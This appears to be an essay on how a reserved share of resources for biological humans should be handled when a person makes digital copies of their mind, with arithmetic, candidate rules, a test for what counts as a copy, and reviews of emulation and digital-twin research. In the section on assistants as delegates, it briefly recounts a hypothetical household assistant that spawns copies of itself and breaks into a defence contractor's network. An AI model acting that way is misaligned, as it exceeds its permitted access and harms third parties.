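# When a human copies their own mind: keeping, splitting or losing a reserved share of resources

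## What the reserved share protects, and how copying threatens it

A digital mind runs on a computer instead of in a biological brain. The term covers emulations, which reproduce the workings of a scanned human brain, and artificial intelligences, if they have minds or come to have them. Emulation would be the most direct way to make a digital copy, a running program that has a particular person's memories, character and aims and could claim to be that person. The biological human a copy descends from is the original, for as long as that human lives. An original and all the copies descended from them form a line.

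Nobody has made a digital copy of a human being. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. In September 2026, a new wiring map of the male fruit fly's nervous system set off a craze for virtual flies that played video games. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) pointed out in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that nobody had uploaded even a fly. Most of the demonstrations whose code he could find did not run the full loop from sensation to movement.

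There is a small literature on how humans and digital minds could share a world. One idea in it is a reserved share, a part of society's resources that belongs to biological humans. Each human has an equal entitlement to this share, and growing digital populations cannot dilute it. We need to understand why there should be a reserve before we can ask what should happen to a person's entitlement when they make digital copies of their own mind.

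### The dilution argument

The fullest case for the threat from copying comes from *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), a book chapter by Shulman and Bostrom, then researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They note that software can be copied quickly and exactly wherever there is hardware to run it. Manufacturers will keep building hardware as long as its output pays for it, so a population expansion that would take humans centuries could happen within a fraction of one human lifetime. Competition among the new minds could then push wages down to the cost of running a digital mind, which may be too little for a human to live on. Humans would then depend on transfer payments just as the number of other claimants was growing very fast.

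Suppose the state responds to unemployment with a universal basic income, and digital minds have at least as good a claim to it as humans do. If everyone gets the same amount, the payment has to fall as the number of claimants grows, dropping below what a human needs and towards what a digital mind needs. If the state instead spends its money where it does the most good, nearly all of it goes to digital minds, because the sum that keeps a human alive for a day might keep a digital mind running for a year. Elsewhere in the chapter, Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy for one human month could sustain ten digital minds for a year. A human would then cost 120 times as much to keep, and an equal payment set at digital subsistence would support a human for about three days a year.

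They see two possible solutions and expect that some combination will be needed. Society can favour humans over digital minds of equal moral status and greater need, or it can restrict how digital minds reproduce, which would violate reproductive liberty if applied to humans.

One reply is that equal treatment does not require equal payments. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a forum post from Arb Research, notes that many states pay disabled citizens more because they need more, and that few people call this unfair to everyone else. A state could pay humans more for the same reason. The post also objects that Shulman and Bostrom assume, without much argument, that digital minds will be cheap to maintain.

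The first point seems right, but it defends the principle of paying according to need without showing that the budget can cover it. If 1,000 humans each need 120 units a year, each digital mind needs 1, and the annual budget is 240,000 units, everyone's needs can be met until there are 120,000 digital minds. A single mind would pass that number after seventeen doublings. From then on, someone has to receive less than they need, unless the state limits the number of claimants or puts part of the budget out of their reach. The second complaint is stronger, because if digital minds turned out to be expensive, their numbers would grow more slowly and the shortage would come later, perhaps much later.

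### How much to reserve

Putting part of the budget out of reach sounds like a large concession to ask of a digital majority. Shulman and Bostrom argue that it could be a tiny one. They compare three policies, using the word "super-beneficiaries" for minds that turn resources into well-being far more efficiently than humans can:

- (A) humans get 100% of resources;
- (B) super-beneficiaries get 100%;
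- (C) super-beneficiaries get 99.99% and humans get 0.01%.

Someone who wants the largest possible total of well-being will rate C at about 99.99% of B. Someone who cares about humans in the ordinary way may, the paper suggests, rate C at 90% of A or better, because an economy run by digital minds would be many orders of magnitude richer than today's. If total wealth grew a millionfold, 0.01% of it would be a hundred times today's total. So before anyone knows which side will prevail, both have reason to give up some chance of their favourite outcome for a better chance of C.

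The 90% figure is the weak point in the argument. The Arb Research post notes that a very rich economy does not by itself make the remaining 99.99% of resources nearly worthless to humans. Shulman and Bostrom presumably think that extra wealth adds less and less to an already excellent life, but they do not say so explicitly, and Bostrom had allowed in an earlier paper that there might be new ways of living very well that require a lot of resources.

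The bargain can still be worth taking at a much lower figure, though. If a human-centred person values A at 1, B at 0 and C at *v*, they should prefer a guaranteed C to a gamble between A and B whenever the chance of winning A is below *v*. They should therefore hold out only if they think the chance that humans will keep everything is above 90% when *v* is 0.9, or above 50% when *v* is 0.5. Few people who expect digital minds to outnumber and outpace humans could be even that confident.

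Bostrom and Shulman (2023) are more generous to humans in a later list of theses, *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*. They hold that all of humanity should have a significant slice of the gains if things go well, and they offer three minimum levels, for which they think the cases are "plausible but decreasingly strong". First, everybody should have access to at least a fantastically good life, including the option of "posthuman" paths of development. Second, everybody should have at least one quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe, assuming no extraterrestrials have a claim to it. Third, incumbent humanity should control a significant fraction of all accessible natural resources and wealth, for example 10%, broadly distributed.

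These levels are very far apart. A quadrillionth each for 8 billion people comes to 0.0008% of the total, less than a tenth of the human portion under policy C. The 10% level is a thousand times the policy C portion and would give each person 12,500 quadrillionths. Bostrom and Shulman put forward the whole list, including these figures, "very tentatively". They say they are not ready to endorse it with confidence and describe it as a way of inviting discussion. They ask only for a broad distribution of the 10%. Equal entitlements are a simplification that makes the effect of copying easier to see.

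### One person, 99 copies

Suppose a reserved pool yields 1,000,000 units a year, which 1,000 people share equally, so each receives 1,000. One of them then makes 99 copies of themselves. If the pool's administrators use per-head counting, dividing the pool equally among all claimants, copies included, each of the 1,099 claimants gets about 910 units. The copier and the 99 copies together collect about 91,000 units, or 9.1% of the pool, up from 0.1%. Each of the other 999 people loses about 9% of their income from the pool, although they have done nothing to cause it.

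If *N* people share the pool equally and one of them makes *c* copies, who also get equal shares, everyone else loses a fraction *c*/(*N* + *c*) of what they had, and the copier and the copies together hold (1 + *c*)/(*N* + *c*) of the pool.

| Copies made by one person | Each claimant receives | The line's part of the pool | Loss to each other person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.1% | none |
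| 99 | 910 | 9.1% | 9.0% |
| 999 | 500 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 9,999 | 91 | 90.9% | 90.9% |

The copier as an individual also drops to 910. The gain goes to the line, and the original profits only if the copies pool enough of their income with the original's. Copies that share the original's aims might well do so. The original would then be tempted to make any copy that brings in more than it costs to run, and Shulman and Bostrom expect running costs to be low.

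Others would presumably copy themselves too. If each of the 1,000 people made 99 copies, there would be 100,000 claimants with 10 units each. Each person and their copies would again have 1,000 units in total, now split among 100 minds. Someone who had declined to copy would get about 10 units, a hundredth of their old income, even though the reserve was meant to protect people like them.

How soon copying harms others depends on the form of the guarantee. If humanity as a group is guaranteed a fixed percentage, like the 10%, even the first copy reduces everyone's share, as in the example. If each person is guaranteed a fixed amount, like the quadrillionth, copying at first takes nothing from other humans, because each copy's share comes from resources not already guaranteed to them. But the total guaranteed has no limit, and fifty doublings of a single mind make more than a quadrillion minds.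 Giving each of them a quadrillionth would use up everything there is.

The same arithmetic applies to votes, where the worry is more familiar. In the example above, 999 copies are enough to give one person's line a majority. AI Frontiers' commentary *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) opposes blanket bans on legal status for AI, but warns that if AI systems could vote, one company could manufacture a huge bloc of voters by copying them. Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”*, expects that AI systems with the vote would rapidly outweigh all human voters, because they can be cloned and humans cannot.

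### Why a reserve for humans does not settle the matter

A reserve excludes digital minds that have no connection to a human holder. A company that runs a million artificial workers gains nothing from it, because neither the company nor the workers belong to the class the reserve protects. A person who copies their own mind is a different case, because they are a biological human who held a valid entitlement before copying, and the copies remember holding it.

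One possible rule is that only biological humans qualify, so the copies get nothing because they have no bodies, and the original keeps its share as before. This rule needs a defence. Bostrom and Shulman think that an emulation can amount to survival for the human it came from, much as waking from a coma does, so a copy could claim with some justice that the entitlement was its own. Their first minimum level also promises people posthuman options, and it would be odd if taking up such an option voided the rest of the guarantee. The rule may also be discriminatory. Shulman and Bostrom allow that very alien digital minds may be owed different things from humans, but they say that this reason does not apply to minds very similar to ours, such as whole brain emulations.

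It is also unclear whether the original should keep their full share after copying. Shulman and Bostrom ask what would happen if people could pour garden debris into a reactor and get a baby every few minutes. They think societies would surely restrict the practice, since otherwise a few enthusiasts could bankrupt the welfare system. Societies might require parents to post a bond for each child's needs, or issue permits under a quota. So a society may sometimes require even ordinary humans to give something up in order to multiply, and someone who copies their mind could have to give up some or all of their share.

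That leaves three candidate rules. Under the keep rule, the original keeps a full share and the copies get nothing from the reserved pool. Under the split rule, the original and all the copies divide the original's one share. Under the lose rule, the original forfeits the share by copying. All three stop one person's copies from shrinking anyone else's entitlement. They differ in how they affect the copier and the copies, and so in who is tempted to copy, who is deterred and who is left destitute. Shulman and Bostrom mention something like the split rule for political power, under which a person who duplicated themselves might have to share their own vote with the duplicates.

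No country has created a reserved share for biological humans, so no legislature has had to decide how copying would affect one. In the United States, a copy would probably have no claim to such a share. AI Frontiers reports that AI systems are not legal persons there, and that Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have passed laws to keep it that way. Idaho's law, the earliest of these, also denied personhood to animals, inanimate objects and environmental entities, and the public argument at the time was mainly about environmentalism and animal rights. Nobody has yet made a digital copy of a human, so no court has had to decide whether such a law applies to one. There may also be a way around these laws. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) reports that Delaware is exploring a type of company that an AI agent could run by itself, which would in practice give the agent the rights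 of a corporation. If copies could also run such companies, they could control property without being legal persons, though they would still have no entitlement as human beings.

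## Telling copying apart from using AI assistants

The keep, split and lose rules all need an event that triggers them. Making a digital copy is the obvious trigger, but officials would still have to decide which programs count as copies. People already let AI agents read their email and act for them, and some have built chatbots that imitate them. Someone could lose part of their income for using ordinary software if the trigger is too broad, or pass off a copy of their mind as an assistant if it is too narrow.

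Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, separate "personalized" agents, which are tools adapted to a user, from "personal" agents, which replicate the user's voice and reasoning. That is the right contrast, but it describes what a builder intends, and an official needs to know whether the builder has succeeded. The proposals for a reserve include no test for this, so the one below is new, though parts of it come from work on other questions. It starts from the reserve's purpose, which is to keep new claimants from shrinking each human's share.

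### Four candidate criteria

An official could judge by origin, asking whether someone made the program from this person's brain or from data about them. This is fairly easy to check because builders keep records, but it would count far too many programs as copies. Wellyanto and colleagues built a chatbot from one man's message archive, which held 434,085 messages from conversations with 2,949 other people. He had written only 38.9% of the messages. If origin were enough, the chatbot would arguably be a copy of everyone in the archive, and any assistant that learns from its user's inbox would be a copy of everyone who had written to that user.

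Resemblance is closer to what matters. A program with a person's memories, character and aims has some basis for claiming to be that person. But resemblance alone would include a brain scan sitting on a disk, which may contain all of someone's memories but has no use for an income. It would also exclude altered copies. A person could delete a year of memories from each copy, or give each one a new ambition, and then argue that none of them matches. Copies would also stop matching over time through divergence, the growing difference between an original and a copy as each has its own experiences. The test should therefore compare the two as they were when the program first ran, and require a close match rather than a perfect one.

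A third possible test is whether the program has interests of its own, meaning that things can go well or badly for it. If it has none, nobody is worse off when it receives nothing. But this test includes every digital mind that matters morally, whether or not it was copied from the person. It is also very hard to apply. Cold Takes' *Digital People FAQ*, by the blogger Holden Karnofsky, points out that a detailed enough copy would insist that it was conscious, for the same reasons its original would, and that probably no argument would change its mind. Officials who required proof of consciousness before recognising a copy might never recognise one.

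The last candidate is whether the program could claim the person's entitlement in its own right. This addresses the danger directly, because only a new claimant can dilute the pool. The test should depend on whether the program has grounds for the claim, not on whether it makes one, since anyone can prompt a chatbot to write "I am Maria and this is my share", and a builder could train a real copy of Maria never to say so. The test could also become circular. Under the keep rule copies get nothing from the pool, so one could argue that no copy has a claim, and therefore that nobody has ever made a copy. To avoid this, the official has to ask what claim the program would have if there were no rule about copies.

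### The test and its cases

Put together, these points give a test with two steps.

1. A program is a digital copy of a person if someone made it from that person's brain or records (directly or through an earlier copy), it has run, and when it first ran it had enough of the person's memories, character and aims to make a serious case for being them.
2. Making a copy triggers the rule only if it leaves the line with more claimants than before.

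Officials would presume that a program that passes the first step has interests unless someone showed otherwise. The test keeps origin as a criterion to exclude people and programs that merely happen to be alike, as identical twins often are.

| Case | Made from the person? | Their memories, character and aims? | Interests of its own? | Grounds to claim the share? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
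| Ten thousand hired AI agents | Only if they learn from the person's data | No | Unknown | No | Not copying |
| Chatbot trained on someone's diaries | Yes | Style and some opinions | Doubtful | No | Not copying |
| Model that predicts a person's answers | Yes | Some opinions | Doubtful | No | Not copying |
| Stored brain scan, never run | Yes | In stored form only | None while stored | Not yet | Not copying yet |
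| Accurate scan, run once | Yes | Yes | Presumed | Yes | Copying |
| Partial emulation | Yes | Depends on the part | Depends on the part | Depends on the part | Decide by resemblance |
| Upload that destroys the brain, one successor | Yes | Yes | Presumed | Yes | A copy, but no extra claimant |
| Assistant with moral status | Usually not | No | Yes | Not to this share | Not copying |

The ten thousand agents are probably copies of one another, since an operator can start the same software ten thousand times. Copying the software doesn't create anyone who could claim to be the person who hired the agents.

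A stored scan is a harder case. Dearnaley (2023), in *3. Uploading*, a forum post on the ethics of mind uploading, proposes that a biological original, their uploads and any backups should share one vote and one set of rights, but leaves open how to divide these. If a backup counted for as much as a living member of the line, someone with nine backups and a share of 1,000 units a year would have to live on 100, while the other 900 went to files that could not use them. This would also discourage people from keeping backups, which are a kind of life insurance. But whoever holds a backup can create new claimants very quickly, perhaps thousands in an afternoon. A sensible compromise would be to require people to register their backups but not reduce their share until a backup runs.

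Running the scan even once, by contrast, creates someone with the person's memories who has experiences of their own, and stopping the program afterwards does not undo that. How long such a copy must run before any money is transferred belongs with the other questions about short-lived copies.

Partial emulations have no natural cut-off. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* calls a model "whole brain" if it includes at least 90% of the brain's neurons, which is reasonable for neuroscience but works poorly for this rule. About four-fifths of a human's neurons are in the cerebellum, which mainly coordinates movement, so a model without a cerebellum would fall far short of 90% but could still have most of a person's memories and character. A model of the visual cortex alone would have almost none of them. The report also grades models on how much of a personality they reproduce, from no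 traits to a complete profile, and on whether they can learn over seconds, days or years. Those scales would be much more useful to an official applying the rule.

When an upload destroys the brain and leaves one successor, there is still only one claimant, so nobody else's share shrinks. Dearnaley treats this case the same way and lets the upload inherit the person's vote and rights. Whether a share meant for biological humans should pass to a successor with no body is a separate question, and the trigger can be applied without answering it. If someone starts the same file a second time, the second start is the trigger. Gradual replacement also carries no penalty, because there is only one claimant throughout, however one describes the result. Cold Takes imagines engineers replacing a brain's neurons one at a time with digital devices until no biological neurons remain.

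An assistant with moral status may be owed a great deal, including enough computing power to go on existing. But it has no basis for claiming to be the person it works for, so its needs are met from the general budget instead of the reserved pool. Cold Takes allows for digital people who never came from a human brain, and they would be in the same position. It also imagines digital couples having a child whose mind is a hybrid of theirs. An even mixture would probably not be a copy of either parent, but a "child" with 99% of one parent's memories and aims would be, and the requirement of a close match is meant to identify such copies.

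### Brain emulation in late 2026

The most complete attempts at brain emulation are of very small animals, and scientists dispute whether even these count as emulations. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* distinguishes a simulation, which matches a brain's outputs, from an emulation, which matches them by reproducing the same internal causes. Models based on the wiring diagram of the nematode worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, now reproduce specific behaviours in a simulated body.

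In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the model had over 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, the junctions between neurons, and it controlled a virtual body in a physics simulator. The company was more cautious in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), where it called the fly a work in progress and a first step.

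Two weeks after the announcement, researchers released a result that makes such demonstrations less convincing. They had used a neural network based on a worm's wiring to move a digital fruit fly's body, as The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reported. If a worm's wiring can do that, a walking virtual fly is poor evidence that the fly's own wiring produces the walking. The machine learning that links the network to the body may produce much of the movement. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, responded to the Eon episode by calling for careful definitions and agreed measures of success, which a legal rule on copying would also need.

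The map behind the September craze for virtual flies is larger, with over 166,000 neurons according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. Januszewski and Jain (2026) presented it in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map*. It covers the brain and central nervous system of a male fly, and the research institute HHMI Janelia made it with Google and other partners. Such a map is still far from a working brain. Mineault explains that it records how many connections run from one neuron to another, but not how strong each connection is, how long a signal takes to cross it, or how each neuron behaves electrically. In one influential fly model, every neuron has the same properties and all the connections are scaled by a single constant.

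That shortcut produced some simple behaviours, partly because flies are wired much alike and their behaviour depends mostly on that wiring. Mineault notes that learning matters more in the mammalian cortex. A wiring count omits the strength of connections, which is a serious gap for anyone hoping to copy a particular human, because the memories and habits that distinguish one person from another probably depend heavily on it.

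Mapping a whole human brain is also far beyond present methods. The largest piece that scientists have imaged at the level of synapses is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* says that they had fully checked only 104 of the roughly 16,000 neurons in that piece. Storing a map of a whole human brain would take at least two billion terabytes. Supercomputers have run simulations approaching the size of a human brain, but these were feasibility tests with simplified neurons. They could not have been copies of anyone, because nobody has a complete wiring map of any human brain.

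With present methods, nobody could make a detailed copy of their own brain and survive. To see individual synapses, technicians fix a dead brain chemically, remove it and cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick. Scans of living brains are much too coarse. The first human emulation would therefore probably be an upload that destroyed the brain, and the line would gain a second claimant only when somebody ran the file again.

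### Digital twins

However, a living person can leave a large amount of data. A "digital twin" here is a language model given information about one person so that it answers as they would. These twins are the nearest thing today to a copy of a living person, and researchers have tested them on thousands of people.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built digital twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities and preferences. They ran 19 new studies in which 1,784 of those people and their twins answered the same questions. They measured accuracy as one minus the average gap between a person's answer and their twin's, as a fraction of the answer scale. The twins scored 0.748, only slightly more than the 0.746 scored by a model given just 14 demographic facts about each person. A model given no information about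 them scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629.

A twin can do well on this measure without capturing anyone in particular, because people are fairly similar to one another. Correlation is more informative because it measures whether people who score higher than others on a question have twins who also score higher. The average correlation across 164 outcomes was only 0.20, where 1 would be perfect. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) similarly found that, on personality questionnaires, models with low average error often stayed close to the population average. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, though a limited one.

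Some later results are better. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, made twins of 500 participants in a long-running German household survey and tested them on 183 withheld questions. The best accuracy was 78.8% and the best correlation was 0.59. The task was probably easier than Peng and colleagues' task, since the test questions came from the same survey as the twins' data instead of from new experiments. Kinzinger and Hartmann call every twin "by design a lossy representation" and want it to be close enough for market research, but they do not claim to have reproduced anyone.

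The most impressive scores come from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), by Park, Zou and colleagues, who have since updated it with a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. An AI interviewer spoke to each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours, and the participants also filled in surveys and played economic games for real money. Two weeks later, they answered the same questions again, which showed how consistent each participant's answers were.

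| Source of the predicted answer | Matches with the person's survey answers |
|---|---|
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Model given demographic facts only | 60.4% |
| Model given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person, two weeks later | 79.5% |

The twins built from the most information therefore closed about two-thirds of the gap between guessing the most common answer and matching people's answers as well as people matched their own on a second attempt. The extra information did not help on the economic games. The average error was 0.29 with interviews and surveys, 0.27 with demographics alone, and 0.21 for the participants' own second attempt. This failure matters more for the test than a few more points on a questionnaire would, because what people do with money is good evidence about their aims.

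All these studies compare answers to set questions, but Wellyanto and colleagues tested conversation. In their game, a judge chats by text with two hidden players, a friend of the judge and someone pretending to be that friend. With only humans playing, judges picked the right person in 17 of 30 rounds. The researchers then added the chatbot built from the message archive and recruited 20 of the man's friends and colleagues. The chatbot also had his personality scores and a 2,400-word autobiography. Judges preferred the chatbot to a human friend imitating him in 7 of 10 rounds, and picked the man himself over the chatbot in 13 of 20. With so few rounds, neither result differs reliably from chance. The chatbot ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google has since retired, so a current model might well do better.

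Winning every round would not have shown that a chatbot was a copy. The organisers gave the players a topic, such as rescuing an elephant from a skyscraper, and discouraged questions like what the judge had given the friend for their last birthday, because those would have made the game too easy. But an official would want to ask such questions. Some of the friends' comments also suggest that shared memories help tell a person from a chatbot. One friend trusted the real man because he brought up New Orleans, where they had been to a bachelor party, while the chatbot saw the same exchange and did not mention the city.

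### Whether an accurate imitation would be a copy

Dearnaley thinks the method of making an upload hardly matters. The upload might reproduce every synapse, or it might be an ordinary language model trained first on data about humans in general and then on gigabytes or even petabytes of data about one person. He argues that if it simulates the person accurately enough, it will have human goals and desires and will resent being treated as a second-class citizen. He would therefore count it as an upload and have it share a single vote with the original and any other copies.

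The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* uses a language model trained on a diary as its example of something that is not an emulation. The model could learn the writer's style and opinions, but the diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. If asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, the model would most likely invent one, whereas an emulation would either recall the event or report that it could not.

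These positions are more compatible than they look, because Dearnaley is discussing a simulation that is already accurate, while the brain report explains why one built from a diary would not be. The main disagreement is over how much a record of someone's behaviour can ever contain. Dearnaley seems right about what should trigger the rule. If a program really had Maria's memories, character and aims, building it from her recordings instead of her brain would not defeat its claim to be Maria. But a memory that she never mentioned, and that never visibly affected her, leaves little or no trace in recordings, however many petabytes there are. Programs built from such data will therefore tend to fail on memory even if they do well on opinions.

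An official could check whether a program is a copy by asking it about memories that the original, while alive, had privately recorded and that appear in no other document or message. The official could also compare the program's opinions and choices with the original's, using the two baselines from the twin studies: a model that knows only the person's demographics, and the person's own answers two weeks later. A program would pass if it recalled the private memories, matched the original clearly better than the demographic model did, and came close to the original's own consistency. The twins in these studies have not shown anything like this. The check would be less useful after a destructive upload, when there is no original left to ask, but then there is usually no extra claimant either.

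Human memory is unreliable too, so a few wrong answers should not decide whether a program is a copy. An official also should not rely only on questions about the past, since a builder could coach a program to pass the test or a copy to fail it.

### Assistants as delegates

The test identifies copies, but officials would also need a way to track everything else. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) addresses a related problem in liability law. It opens with a household assistant that starts seventeen copies of itself to improve an internet connection, consults several other AI systems, and ends up breaking into a defence contractor's network. Before a court can hold anyone responsible, it has to know which AI broke in and how many AIs there were.

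They distinguish "thin" from "thick" identification. Thin identification ties every action of an AI to a human principal, the person on whose behalf it acts, much as banks have to know who is behind an account. Thick identification divides AIs into separate, lasting agents according to their goals. They argue that the law also needs thick identification, because owners cannot foresee or supervise everything that capable agents do. It would be absurd, for example, if the law could punish only the shop when a shop worker commits a murder.

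Their example of identical twins shows why goals matter. Suppose Anna gets the blame whenever Betty misbehaves. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty, and the law has to treat them as two agents. Now suppose both are content so long as either gets what she wants. Anna will happily confess to Betty's crimes or transfer her assets to protect them from seizure, so the law has to treat the pair as one agent and penalise both.

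For AIs, Arbel and colleagues propose an "algorithmic corporation", a company that humans own and AIs run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Each of its legal acts would need a digital certificate identifying the company. The AIs in charge would need the company's money and computing power to pursue their goals, so they would have a reason to share control only with AIs that had the same goals.

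Thin identification is the more useful part of this for the reserve. A register could list each assistant under the human it works for, and that human would own what it earned and answer for what it did. Ten thousand assistants would then be listed under one name, with no entitlements of their own. Even if they ran a company with property, the company would belong to a human who already had a share. Such companies could exist whatever the moral status of the AIs that run them. Arbel and colleagues say that their case does not depend on AIs being conscious, and that consciousness would be a separate reason for treating them as legal persons.

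But an entry in the register would not prove that a program was only an assistant. A human employee also acts for someone else, and is still a person with claims of their own. An original could employ a copy, or hide one by listing it as an assistant, and the copy's earnings would then go to the original as ordinary software income. Cold Takes describes a better arrangement, in which copies would have their own rights and owe their creators nothing. So the official would still have to apply the test to the program itself whenever there was reason to suspect copying.

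Thick identification would be a poor way to decide who gets a share. It would count a swarm of assistants with different goals as many agents, although none of them could claim to be the holder. It would also count an original and a copy with identical aims as one agent until their aims diverged, and then as two. That makes sense for deterrence but less sense for income, because two people who agree about everything each still need their own food.

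### The owner of ten thousand assistants

An obvious objection is that someone with thousands of AI assistants can earn as much as someone with thousands of copies, perhaps more. Under the split rule or the lose rule, the copier gives up some or all of their share, while the owner of the assistants gives up nothing. If both have gained the same advantage over their neighbours, it seems arbitrary to reduce the share of only one of them.

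The natural reply is that the rule guards against new claimants, not productivity. In the earlier example of the person with 99 copies, per-head counting gave that line about 90,000 more units a year, all of it from the other 999 people. If the person had instead hired 10,000 agents that each earned 9 units a year after costs, the gain would again have been 90,000 units, but everyone else would still have received their full 1,000 from the pool. The reply works in this case because only the copier's gain comes out of the reserve.

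It works less well outside the pool. If a few people own most of the assistants, they may bid up the price of land and other things in limited supply, and everyone else's 1,000 units will buy less. A reserve that held a fixed fraction of land and energy directly would suffer less than one that paid out a fixed sum of money. Taxing the owners could also help. But a rule about copying is the wrong way to address this, because the problem is concentrated wealth, and it would be just as bad if the workers were copies who drew nothing from the pool.

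The complaint has more force against a rule that takes the original's share away. If the administrators refuse to pay copies anything extra, a copier takes no more from the pool than the owner of the assistants does. The need to keep out new claimants is then a reason to limit the whole line to one share, but not to leave it with none. Anyone who defends taking the share away has to find some other difference between the two people. They might point out that a copier has created someone with needs, who may end up destitute, while the owner of ordinary software can switch it off without wronging anybody. That difference is real, but it seems to be a reason to make the copier provide for the copies, which is harder for a copier who has just lost their income.

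## Why identical twins and biological clones are different

Identical twins have the same genes, yet each would hold a full share of any resources reserved for humans. A human clone, if anyone made one, would presumably hold a full share too. Someone who loses income for making a digital copy could fairly ask why the rule treats them worse than the mother of twins.

The answer depends on why copying is a problem, and there are two separate reasons. First, a copy duplicates a claim somebody already holds. Maria has one share, but after she is copied, two minds remember having it. Second, copies can multiply fast enough to drain a pool, regardless of whose memories they have. The dilution argument from Shulman and Bostrom mostly concerns this second problem. Each problem can occur without the other. A single copy of Maria duplicates her claim without straining the pool. A million new AI workers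 could strain a pool open to everyone, even if none of them duplicated an existing claim.

### Twins

Identical twins begin as one embryo, which splits within about two weeks of fertilisation. The split happens before either twin has made a promise, bought a house or received any income, so neither can later say that the other is living on their money.

Some people think an embryo has the full moral status of an adult from conception. On that view, one person with rights might become two. *Must Objects Which Undergo Fission Cease to Exist?* (2026) treats identical twinning as a case of what philosophers call fission, where one person is continued by two or more. A reserve can avoid the difficulty by starting each entitlement at birth. Even if entitlements started at conception, the only shared past the twins could argue about would be a few days as a cluster of cells.

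Alaska runs a scheme a little like a reserve, which since 1982 has paid most residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. The Alaska Statutes (2024), in *Sec. 43.23.005. Eligibility*, grant one dividend a year to each eligible individual and let parents claim for their children. A baby qualifies if an eligible resident gave birth to or adopted them in either of the two previous calendar years. The section has no exception for twins, so parents can claim a dividend for each twin.

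Nobody seems to find this unfair, perhaps because twins are rare and the payment is modest. The Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026) puts this year's payment at $1,200, far less than it costs to raise a child. But Alaska would also pay ten siblings born one at a time. People who accept that are treating each child as a new person with their own claim, and being genetically identical to a sibling doesn't change that.

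### Clones

A human clone would start life as a baby. To make one by nuclear transfer, the method that produced Dolly the sheep, a technician would remove the nucleus from an egg, replace it with the nucleus of a body cell from the donor, and use an electric current to start cell division. The embryo would then have to grow in a womb. The child would have the donor's genes, apart from a little DNA from the egg, but not the donor's memories, promises or property.

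The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cloning* reports that the philosophers John Harris and Michael Tooley argue a clone would essentially be a "delayed" twin, perhaps generations younger than the donor. The essay *What If Everyone Was A Clone?* similarly describes clones as identical twins separated in time, and criticizes science fiction for treating them like AIs copied in a computer.

Ordinary twins could also be born decades apart if a clinic split an embryo, implanted one half in 2030 and froze the other until 2060. The younger sister would have no claim to the older one's house or savings, but she would have as good a claim to a share of her own as anyone else born in 2060. A clone of the older sister, if also born in 2060, seems to deserve no less.

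Critics of the comparison point out that ordinary twins don't bring each other up. A clone raised by her donor might feel that someone had already lived her life, and relatives might constantly compare the two. These are serious worries about the child's freedom, but they don't suggest that she would remember being the donor. They are also a reason to give her an income of her own, since she may need the means to leave if she is under pressure to repeat the donor's life. Taking her share away would also be a clear case of what the bioethicist Julian Savulescu calls "clonism", discrimination against people for a difference that has no moral significance.

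Suppose Maria signs an agreement to divide her share with any duplicates. Her digital copy would remember signing it, and might remember thinking the terms were fair. A biological clone would know of the agreement only if someone told her, and could reasonably say it had nothing to do with her. If Maria died, her digital copy could ask to keep receiving her share, but a clone would be a newborn whose entitlement was just beginning.

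All this is still hypothetical, because nobody has credibly reported the birth of a cloned human. Cloning other mammals has become routine in several countries, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that miscarriages, stillbirths and developmental abnormalities remain common. Human reproductive cloning is a crime in France, Singapore and other places. Britain and Belgium let scientists clone human embryos for research but not transfer them to a womb. A 2005 United Nations declaration calls for a general ban.

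The University of Melbourne's *Ethical issues in human embryos research shape new global guidelines* explains that scientists' own rules, the 2021 guidelines of the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR), also prohibit any attempt to start a pregnancy with a cloned embryo. The ISSCR (2025) revision changed only the section on embryo models grown from stem cells, so the prohibition stands.

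A ban on cloning would not settle what happens to a clone born despite it. The child would have done nothing wrong and would need as much as any other child. In Alaska she would probably qualify for a dividend, since the Alaska Statutes' *§ 43.23.295. Definitions* defines an individual simply as a natural person.

### The time needed to add 99 people

Twinning adds people to a pool very slowly. *A Decade of Decline in Twin Childbearing in the United States, 2014–2024* (Martin and Osterman, 2026) counted 109,195 births in twin deliveries in 2024, or 30.1 per 1,000 births, down from 33.9 in 2014. Worldwide, about one baby in 42 is a twin, according to the University of Oxford's *Twin Peaks*. Most of these are fraternal twins, who come from two eggs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a rate of 3.5 per 1,000 children for natural twinning, evidently meaning identical twins. Even with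 fraternal twins included, and counting one extra person per pair, twinning added only about 54,600 people in the United States in 2024, or 1.5% of some 3.6 million births.

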